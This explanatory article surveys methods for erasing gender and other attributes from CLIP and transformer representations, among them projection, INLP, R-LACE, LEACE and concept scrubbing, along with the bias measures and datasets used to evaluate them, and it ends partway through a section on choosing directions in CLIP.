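# Removing social bias from vision-language models and transformers by editing a few directions in their representations

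## How models represent social attributes, and how bias is measured

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that processes images and text together. Some match pictures with descriptions, and others write text about a picture. They turn their input into long lists of numbers called vectors. So do transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, which process text or images as sequences of vectors, layer by layer. A simple classifier can often predict gender, race or age from these vectors. When an image search uses the same vectors to choose photographs for "a doctor", stereotypes in the training data can affect the results.

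Since about 2016, researchers have tried to reduce this bias by editing a model's representations directly. A protected attribute (a personal characteristic such as gender, race or age) seems to occupy only a few of the hundreds of directions in a representation. If so, an engineer can delete, rotate or rebalance those directions and leave the rest of the model alone. This is appealing mostly because retraining a large model is expensive, while such an edit may take one matrix multiplication. Whether the edit works depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

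### Embeddings and CLIP

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents an image or a text. It helps to picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. To compare two embeddings, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If both vectors have length 1, the numerator alone gives the result.

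Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, the image-text matching model used in most work on vision-language debiasing. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs share one space. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowering it for the more than one billion mismatched pairs in the batch. Training required no gender or race labels. Encoding any visual feature that distinguishes one caption from another helps reduce the training loss, and perceived gender is plainly such a feature.

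Researchers test debiasing methods on three uses of CLIP. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a nurse", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. "Zero-shot" means the model needs no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way.

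The bias also depends on which classes the user chooses. Radford and colleagues classified 10,000 face photographs using a list of classes that included "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals. The model assigned 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women to crime-related classes. It assigned about 14% of the images of Black people to animal classes, compared with less than 8% for every other racial group. When the researchers added the class "child", the share of images of children aged 3 to 9 assigned to a crime-related or animal class fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, though the embeddings of the photographs had not changed.

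Text-to-image retrieval reverses the comparison by scoring many images against one text query and ranking them by cosine similarity. The third use, image generation, involves only CLIP's text encoder. A generator such as Stable Diffusion takes the text embedding of a prompt and produces a picture to match it, so a bias towards men in the embedding of "a photo of a doctor" can lead to a series of pictures of men.

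A generative vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question or instruction, and writes an answer piece by piece, whereas CLIP can only score text that someone supplies. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler predictor that ignored word order. Replacing word prediction with matching captions to images made that simpler system another four times as efficient. A generative model's bias shows in the wording of its answers, and the model has no single final embedding to correct. Debiasing methods for these models therefore often change activations, the vectors that a transformer computes at its intermediate layers, while the model is writing.

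### A concept as a few directions

The idea that a social attribute has a direction comes from work on embeddings of single words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a popular set of word embeddings trained on Google News, which represent each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Differences between these vectors carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", and also between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

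To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference within each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than any direction would among ten random vectors. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have meanings that their counterparts lack. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" is a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". Combining several pairs reduces the effect of these extra meanings.

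They then measured how far 327 occupation words leaned along this direction. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.08, which is small but above the average of about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions. An occupation's position between "she" and "he" also correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it was.

To reduce gender bias in word embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues first removed the gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but left it in about 6,400 words that they counted as gendered by definition. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Among the 150 strongest she–he analogies that the embeddings produced, the share that most crowd workers judged to be gender stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she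 is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

These results are good for the associations that the edit targeted, but they provide less evidence about associations between neutral words. In the original embeddings, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" are both associated with women. The edit weakened this pattern, but Bolukbasi and colleagues had no independent standard for how much of it was due to gender, and reported the improvement only as a promising example.

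### Projection, with a worked example

Deleting directions from a vector is called projection. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix A. For an embedding v, the edited embedding is

v' = v − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Aᵀv takes the dot product of v with each column of A, which measures how strongly v overlaps with each direction. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for columns that overlap with one another or have lengths other than 1. This correction matters because the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" overlap heavily, and without it the formula would count their common part twice. Multiplying by A turns the corrected amounts into the part of v that lies within the chosen directions. Subtracting this part from v leaves a vector perpendicular to every column of A.

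Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) applied this formula to CLIP's text embeddings in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. If the columns of A are already perpendicular and of length 1, the middle factor disappears and the operation is multiplication by I − VVᵀ, where V holds the columns and I is the identity matrix. *GGSS* (2026) uses this shorter form in its method for generative vision-language models. The methods disagree mostly about which vectors belong in A, which later sections discuss.

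Suppose a space had just four perpendicular axes: man, woman, older and doctor. (Real embeddings have no such named axes.) The query "a photo of a doctor" has the embedding v = (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.775), which has length 1 and leans towards "man". To remove the first two axes, let the columns of A be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Then Aᵀv is (0.6, 0), the correction changes nothing, and the part to subtract is (0.6, 0, 0, 0). The edited query is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.775).

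A photograph of a male doctor lies at (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) and one of a female doctor at (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). Their similarities to the original query are 0.98 and 0.62, so the man ranks first. The edited query has a dot product of 0.62 with each photograph, so gender no longer affects the ranking.

The example also shows two drawbacks of projection. A user who asks for "a photo of a female doctor", say at (0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.775), ends up with the same edited query as everyone else. *SANER* (2024) objects that projection on CLIP removes gender even when the prompt states it. Projection also shortens the query from 1 to about 0.8, so "older" makes up a larger part of what is left. In *WRING Out The Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) found that projection can amplify bias in concepts that nobody set out to treat. The section on rotation returns to this example.

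### The datasets and their labels

Studies in this area often use four photograph datasets. FairFace contains faces chosen to balance gender, age and race, with two gender categories and seven racial ones. FACET, from Meta AI, has about 32,000 images of people in 52 occupations, annotated for perceived gender, age and skin tone. CelebA contains celebrity faces labeled with yes-or-no attributes, and researchers mostly use it to test whether a model confuses blond hair with being a woman. Flickr30K has 31,783 everyday photographs, each with up to five human-written captions, and researchers use it for retrieval.

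The labels record how a person looked to an annotator or which word a caption used, not how the person identifies. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) labels a Flickr30K photograph male if its caption contains a word such as "man" or "boy", and female if it contains a word such as "woman" or "girl". It then replaces those words with "person" to create neutral queries. It also drops everyone in FACET whom annotators marked as non-binary or unsure, as earlier studies did. Radford and colleagues point out that FairFace, despite its balancing, leaves out large demographic groups entirely. Good scores on these datasets are therefore evidence about only two perceived genders and a handful of racial categories, and they exclude people whom those categories fit badly.

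### Measures of bias

The first measure is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on embeddings to predict a protected attribute. Accuracy is the share of new examples the probe labels correctly, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing scores about 50% when half the test faces are women. If 70% of the faces are men, a probe can score 70% by always answering "man". Radford and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy for gender on FairFace with CLIP's embeddings.

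The other measures look at what the model does. Take a classifier with three classes and a test set of 100 men and 100 women:

| Class that the model assigns | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 30 | 18 |
| Nurse | 10 | 26 |
| Teacher | 60 | 56 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a given class. Here it is 12 percentage points for doctor, 16 for nurse and 4 for teacher. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the gap over the classes, which gives 10.7 points here. The gap does not depend on whether the predictions are right. If 30 of the men and 20 of the women are doctors, a perfectly accurate classifier still has a gap of 10 points for that class.

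The equal opportunity gap uses the true labels to compare how often the model recognises actual members of a class in each group. Suppose it correctly labels 27 of 30 male doctors and 14 of 20 female doctors. The rates are 90% and 70%, so the gap is 20 points, compared with zero for a perfect classifier.

When a model is tested on many classes, an average can hide a large gap in one of them. Lian and colleagues tested an unedited CLIP on 18 FACET occupations and found that the equal opportunity gap between men and women averaged 8.9 points but reached 49.8 for the worst occupation. They also computed gaps for combinations of gender and age on CelebA, because a model can perform equally well across genders and across age groups but still perform poorly for older women.

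Skew describes how far the group shares among retrieved or generated images depart from a reference share. Suppose 70 of the top 100 search results show men and the reference is one half. The usual formula takes the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, for the most over-represented group. Zero means balance. Published versions differ in ways that a reader can easily miss:

- Chuang and colleagues compare with equal shares for all groups. Lian and colleagues compare with the shares in the searched collection, so if 70% of that collection were men, the same result would score 0.
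- Zhao and colleagues also use the collection's shares but ignore the sign of the logarithm, which lets the under-represented group set the score. With a half-and-half collection, the example gives 0.51 instead of 0.34.
- The number of results differs too. Lian and colleagues look at the top 1,000 of about 3,000 Flickr30K images, and Zhao and colleagues at the top 100 of 1,000.

Skew values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same dataset. Skew for gender also cannot be compared with skew for race, because the highest possible value depends on the number of groups. When equal shares are the reference, it is 0.69 with two groups and 1.95 with seven.

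Zhao and colleagues measure gender bias in image generators as the share of pictures showing the more common gender for each profession, averaged over professions. If 7 of 10 pictures show men, the share is 70%; an even split gives 50%. Chuang and colleagues, and later Lian and colleagues, measure the distance between the actual shares and equal ones, which for the same pictures is √((0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)²), or 0.28. Either measure can be converted into the other. Lian and colleagues found an average distance of 0.479 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 over 34 occupations, which means that the more common gender appeared in about 84% of the pictures. Zhao and colleagues found 83% for a newer version of Stable Diffusion and a different list of professions.

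A person or a model has to label these artificial people. Both groups used another vision-language model to label perceived gender, and Lian and colleagues also had three people check the five most skewed prompts. Chuang and colleagues used CLIP itself as the judge and had human annotators check a smaller sample. Any of these figures is less reliable if the judge shares the biases under study.

Worst-group accuracy, the last measure, is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by both class and attribute. For example, a hair-color classifier might be tested on 1,000 faces: 400 dark-haired men (95% correct), 300 dark-haired women (92%), 280 blond women (90%) and 20 blond men (45%). Its overall accuracy is 91.7%, but its worst-group accuracy is 45%. The blond men barely affect the average because they are only 2% of the faces. Real gaps on CelebA are smaller. For a large version of CLIP, Chuang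 and colleagues found 87.6% accuracy on average and 72.8% for the worst group.

Alongside these scores, researchers report performance on ordinary tasks to see what an edit damages. They measure classification by accuracy or a related score, and retrieval usually by recall, the share of queries for which the right image appears among the first few results.

### Two different aims

"Removing gender" from a model can mean making it impossible to read gender from the representation, or making the model treat men and women more evenly in its outputs. Probe accuracy tests the first, and the remaining measures test the second.

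A search can rank men and women equally even when its image embeddings still encode gender. In the worked example, editing the query makes the two doctors rank equally, but the embeddings of the photographs are unchanged, so a probe would read gender from them as easily as before. If image embeddings held no information about gender in any form, a classifier that used them would assign each class to men and women at the same rate, and the demographic parity gap would vanish. Most edits remove much less information than that, since they only aim to prevent linear probes from detecting gender. Even a perfect edit could leave an equal opportunity gap. If 30 men and 20 women were doctors and the model labelled 25 men and 25 women as doctors, it would miss at least 5 of the male doctors but could find all of the female doctors.

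Zhao and colleagues measured both probe accuracy and output bias with the same version of CLIP. When they removed five gender directions from FairFace embeddings, the accuracy of a gender probe fell from 94.7% to 67.7%. The same kind of edit lowered the demographic parity gap on FACET only from 11.60 to 9.94 points. They also tested an older method, which overwrites individual entries of the embedding instead of removing directions. It left probe accuracy on FairFace at 94.0% but lowered the parity gap to 10.15 points, practically the same as the first method given standard deviations of about 0.8 points. In retrieval on Flickr30K, both methods cut the skew by more than half, from 0.172 to 0.070 and 0.074. The probes and the output tests used different photographs, which limits the comparison, but the results give little reason to use a drop in probe accuracy as a proxy for fairer outputs.

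Which aim matters more depends on the use. A company that gives others its embeddings may care about readability, since it cannot control what classifiers they train. Complete removal is not the obvious goal for an image generator, because a picture of a doctor will normally show a person whom viewers take to be a man or a woman. So for Stable Diffusion, Chuang and colleagues left out the full projection and tried to balance gender information instead of eliminating it.

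## Erasing an attribute from text transformers

Researchers who edit text transformers have mostly tried to make gender impossible to read from the representation, an edit known as concept erasure, and then checked whether the model's outputs became fairer. The methods changed considerably between 2020 and 2023. Early ones deleted a few directions found with word lists. Later ones deleted hundreds found by training classifiers, until researchers derived a formula showing that one is enough. Most of the experiments used BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, which is tiny by today's standards.

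### SentenceDebias: principal components of sentence pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction from pairs of single words. That does not carry over directly to BERT, which gives the word "he" a different vector in every sentence. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, therefore built pairs of whole sentences. Their method, SentenceDebias, takes in a pretrained encoder and a list of word pairs such as "man" and "woman", and works as follows:

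1. Collect real sentences that contain one of the words, and write a counterpart for each by swapping the word, so that "he fixed the car" also yields "she fixed the car". Liang and colleagues drew on Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken video reviews.
2. Encode both sentences of each pair.
3. Subtract the pair's mean from both vectors and run a principal component analysis on what is left. Keep the first k components.
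4. Delete these components from the representation of any new sentence by projection.

The paper's pseudocode and equation index the mean in step 3 differently, and the choice of mean affects the result. Read literally, the equation subtracts the average of all male sentences from each male sentence, and does the same for female sentences. That would remove the average difference between the two sets before the analysis, so the components would mostly capture topic and style. Subtracting each pair's own mean keeps the difference.

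Liang and colleagues measured bias with six association tests, which check, for example, whether science words lie closer to male terms than art words do. A score of zero means no association. On BERT, the average size of the scores fell from 0.354 to 0.256. It fell only to 0.298 when they used simple templates, such as "This is" followed by the word, so using varied sentences helped. The score on one test moved from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger association in the opposite direction. Accuracy on a sentiment task dropped from 92.7% to 89.1%.

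SentenceDebias doesn't guarantee that all gender information is removed, because it doesn't test whether a classifier can still find gender outside the deleted components. It also edits every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", because nobody can list all the sentences that ought to be neutral.

### INLP: train a classifier, delete its direction, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the word list with labelled examples. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), takes a set of vectors and their attribute labels. It aims to stop any linear classifier from predicting the attribute more accurately than always guessing the more common label would.

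1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a direction in the same space.
2. Delete that direction from every vector by projection. The classifier now gives the same score to every example, so it is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and delete its direction too. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

The output is one projection matrix that performs all the deletions at once. For a binary attribute, each round costs one dimension.

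Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. A linear classifier could at first perfectly separate male-associated from female-associated words in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. After Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten directions taken from pairs such as "she" and "he", its accuracy was still 80.7%. Ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender, and they ran 300 rounds for one task with BERT.

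That conclusion did not hold up. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out only the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbourhoods of other words less, although INLP did better on the association tests.

### R-LACE: a game against a linear adversary

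INLP deletes whatever direction the current classifier happens to use, which need not be the direction whose loss would hurt all classifiers most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for the most damaging direction by setting up a game between two players:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g(θᵀP xₙ))

Here xₙ is a vector, yₙ is its attribute label, g turns a linear score into a prediction, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. One player picks classifier weights θ to make the loss small, while the other picks P, a projection that deletes k dimensions, to make it large. The user supplies the labelled vectors and chooses k.

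For linear regression, deleting the covariance between the vectors and the label solves the game exactly. For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues had to search for a solution. Projections are awkward to search over because a matrix halfway between two projections is usually not a projection, so they allowed these in-between matrices, which delete some directions only partly. Their algorithm, R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed"), alternates between small improvements to θ and P, and rounds P to a true projection at the end.

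The alternating steps do not always converge. The loss oscillated in practice, so Ravfogel and colleagues regularly froze P, trained a new classifier against it, and stopped once that classifier did no better than guessing. For classification, R-LACE is therefore a good search method with an empirical check, but there is no proof that the search will succeed. Deleting one direction was enough in every gender experiment they ran.

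### Why equal means are necessary and sufficient

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why in *LEACE*. They define linear guardedness to mean that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. (A loss is convex if the penalty for an average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties, as with squared error and the usual logistic loss.) They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

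To see why equal means are sufficient, suppose the embeddings of men and women have the same mean m, and take any linear predictor with score b + w·x. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that group's average score, which is b + w·m for both groups. The predictor therefore does no better than one that always outputs the constant b + w·m.

To see why they are necessary, suppose the means differ. Code the attribute as z = 1 or z = 0, and let p be the share of ones. The best constant guess under logistic loss is the probability p. Now ask how the loss changes when the weights w move slightly away from zero. Its gradient is

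E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two group means. This is not zero, so a small step of w towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, and a linear predictor beats the constant guess.

For a binary attribute, linear guardedness depends only on the difference between the two class means. Any linear edit that sends this vector to zero makes the means equal. INLP kept finding new classifiers because each round removed only part of the difference. An attribute with k categories requires removing at most k − 1 directions. Belrose and colleagues checked this by erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT. Their method removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

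### LEACE, worked in two dimensions

Many different edits send the mean difference to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. It takes in labelled vectors and needs only their means and covariances, so there is no training loop. The general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean. From right to left, LEACE centres the vector and multiplies it by W, which rescales the space so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. It then picks out the part that correlates with the attribute (P is the projection onto that part), undoes the rescaling with W⁺, and subtracts the result from x. If the attribute is binary and the covariance matrix Σ can be inverted, the formula shortens to

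r(x) = x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s]

where s is the covariance of the vectors with the attribute and points along the mean difference. LEACE moves every vector along s, and the fraction gives the distance.

Take two-dimensional vectors with mean zero, covariance Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and covariance with the attribute s = (1, 0). Only the first coordinate carries any linear information about the attribute. The calculation is short:

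- The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so Σ⁻¹s = (1, −1).
- The numerator of the fraction is therefore x₁ − x₂, and the denominator is 1.
- LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)(1, 0) = (x₂, x₂).

An ordinary, orthogonal projection would instead delete the first coordinate and give (0, x₂). Four equally likely points have exactly these covariances if the attribute takes the values +1 and −1. They come from an example by Belrose and colleagues, with the axes swapped:

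| Attribute | Original | After LEACE | After orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| +1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| −1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The group means start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both edits move them to (0, 0). LEACE shifts every point by 1, so its mean squared change is 1. The orthogonal projection shifts two points by 2 and does not move the other two, so its mean squared change is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

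INLP does badly here because it removes both dimensions of the space. A least-squares classifier has weights Σ⁻¹s = (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves the group means at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). These still differ, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the remaining dimension.

### What the oblique projection saves

In the four points, x₁ is the sum of x₂ and the attribute. The orthogonal projection removes all of x₁, including the part it shares with x₂. LEACE subtracts only x₁ − x₂, the part that cannot be predicted linearly from x₂, which leaves the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. This projection is oblique, meaning that it moves points along a line that is not perpendicular to the line they land on.

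LEACE preserves no extra information here, because (x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂) both contain only x₂. More generally, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that a new linear classifier trained on the edited vectors, without any penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions for every projection that deletes the same directions.

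The difference between the orthogonal projection and LEACE matters when the next layer is frozen. If that layer reads x₁, it would receive zero for every input after the orthogonal projection, but a reasonable substitute after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues tested this on Llama language models by editing the last layer and leaving the output weights frozen. They wanted to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (waitresses are women). They measured the factor by which each raised the odds that the model would continue a sentence with "he" rather than "she", where 1 means no influence.

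| Edit | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, and LEACE kept about twice as much of the factual influence as the orthogonal projection did. SPLICE, Holstege and colleagues' own method, is an oblique projection like LEACE, but it also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a label the user cares about, here factual gender. It kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did, though on the older model it raised that influence well above its original level. SPLICE sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers.

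### What the guarantee covers

LEACE computes its means and covariances from a sample, so its guarantee holds only on that sample. On new data, the group means will usually still differ a little after erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data must score at chance, so that result is not evidence of anything else. The guarantee also assumes that the encoder stays fixed. If the encoder keeps training, it can move the attribute into directions that the old projection does not remove. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) addresses this by refitting the eraser every five passes through the training data.

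The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. Two groups with the same mean can still differ in their spread, and *MANCE* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe can detect this difference. A later section covers how much such probes recover.

Even for linear predictors, the theorem is about expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose a linear score gives three men −1, −1 and 2, and three women 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, yet a cut-off at zero correctly classifies four of the six people by gender. For a similar reason, guardedness does not ensure fair decisions. It makes the average linear score equal across groups, but a classifier with several classes picks the class with the highest score. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that the resulting labels can reveal a linearly guarded attribute.

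### Gender in BERT's embeddings, 2020 to 2023

The papers on INLP, R-LACE and LEACE all use the same fairness test. Its dataset holds almost 400,000 short web biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. BERT turns each biography into one vector, and a linear classifier predicts the profession from it. The researchers erase gender from the vectors and then measure the equal opportunity gap for each profession, which is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicts their profession. They combine the 28 gaps by taking their root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

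In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues reported that 300 rounds of INLP cut this gap from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. For this task, they modified the method to train each round's gender classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession, because a classifier can fail to detect gender across the whole dataset but still detect it among nurses.

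The 2022 study of R-LACE compared it with INLP on the same BERT vectors, first compressed to 300 dimensions. The researchers retrained the profession classifier after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5%.

| Edit | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
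| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 10.2 |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by deleting one direction, with almost no loss in performance on the main task. INLP had to delete about a hundred directions, and accuracy on the main task fell by seven points. Accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance, but the fairness gap shrank by only a quarter.

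The result was weaker still for a version of BERT that the researchers had first trained further on the profession task. R-LACE again brought the accuracy of predicting gender close to guessing, from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap fell only from 12.3 to 11.7 points, less than the variation between runs. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between how well gender can be predicted and the size of the gap "is not clear cut".

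Belrose and colleagues repeated the test with LEACE in 2023. Of the three methods, only LEACE brought gender accuracy exactly to chance with a small edit, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. With the original profession classifier, the edit reduced the gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 15.8 points. This undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though the vectors were the same and a linear classifier still could not recover gender from them.

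This seems to me the most useful number in these experiments for anyone who plans to publish erased embeddings, since the people who download them will train their own classifiers. The starting gaps differ from paper to paper, so we can't rank the three methods by comparing their gaps.

### Concept scrubbing: erasing at every layer

Erasing gender from the final vector leaves it available to all the layers before. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE throughout a transformer. It runs in order:

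1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer for a labelled dataset, and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the edit, and pass the edited activations through the layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to what comes out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model would be simpler, but they may not work when switched on together because they no longer match those activations. Fitting them in order requires either storage, up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments, or repeated computation.

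Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on part of speech, not gender, in the LLaMA and Pythia language models. They measured how badly the models predicted text, in bits per byte. Scrubbing with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's figure from 0.69 to 1.73. Deleting the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information. Orthogonal projections raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 that a model would score if it knew only how often each word piece occurs. LEACE also did worse than this baseline on Pythia 12B, where the figure rose from 0.62 to 3.20, against 2.66 for word-piece frequencies alone.

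Scrubbing also exposed a weakness of oblique projections. Unlike orthogonal projections, they can lengthen a vector. In the worked example, LEACE moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is about 1.4 times as long. At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the network produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection wherever the edit would increase the total variance. The blend still guards the attribute because both projections send the mean difference to zero.

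### Speaker gender in speech recognition

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied concept scrubbing to gender in two speech-recognition transformers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They used recordings of people reading English aloud from Librispeech and TIMIT, only the first of which had been used to train the models. At every layer they fitted LEACE to the speakers' recorded gender, and trained linear probes on the activations just before and after the layer.

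The probes scored close to chance on the edited input of each layer, but in the early layers they could read gender almost fully from the output. These layers had converted information that remained in nonlinear form back into a linear signal. This recovery weakened in later layers and did not occur in the last two. Only linear operations follow the last layer in these models, so gender information that remains there in nonlinear form is unlikely to become linear again.

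To find out why the late layers behaved differently, Krishnan and colleagues probed ten evenly spaced moments in each recording. The probes could detect gender throughout the recording in the early layers, but in the last four layers they could detect it only at the very beginning and end, which often contain silence. Training for speech recognition seems to have removed gender from the model's representations of the middle of the recording to make room for information about the words.

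The cost in recognition errors depended on the model:

| Word error rate | Wav2Vec2 before | Wav2Vec2 after | HuBERT before | HuBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% | 19.23% | 21.57% |
| Librispeech | 2.76% | 2.77% | 2.07% | 2.90% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight in most cases, which is fair for Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on Librispeech after scrubbing. These error rates pool all speakers, so they measure how much hiding gender reduced accuracy, but not whether recognition became more equal for men and women.

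## Choosing which directions to remove from CLIP embeddings

Given embeddings with gender labels, LEACE computes exactly which direction to delete. Most people who have tried to debias CLIP used other methods. Some had no labelled images, so they described gender in words and encoded the descriptions with CLIP's text encoder. Others had labelled faces, and either looked for the embedding dimensions that best predicted gender or trained a series of classifiers, as INLP does.

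CLIP scores a photograph by the cosine similarity between its embedding and a text embedding. Applying an orthogonal projection to the text embedding alone gives the same dot product as applying it to both, because the part of the photograph's embedding that the projection would remove is perpendicular to the projected text. An engineer can therefore edit the query and leave millions of stored image embeddings unchanged. The cosine similarity can still differ from the result of projecting both, because projecting the image embedding can change its length.

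### Describing the attribute in words

Chuang and colleagues used text prompts to define the directions. For CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, they used six prompts: "a photo of a man", two variants with the words "male" and "male celebrity", and the female version of each. The embeddings of these prompts are the columns of the matrix A in the projection formula, so choosing the directions requires no labeled images.

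They also tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The prompts for this test described scenery, such as a forest or a beach. Scenery is not a social attribute, but a classifier that mistakes a duck in a forest for a land bird makes the same kind of error as one that mistakes a blond man for a woman.

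As expected, one hair-colour class embedding (presumably dark hair) was closer to the male direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 compared with 0.78 for the female direction. The other class was closer to the female direction, at 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the male direction.

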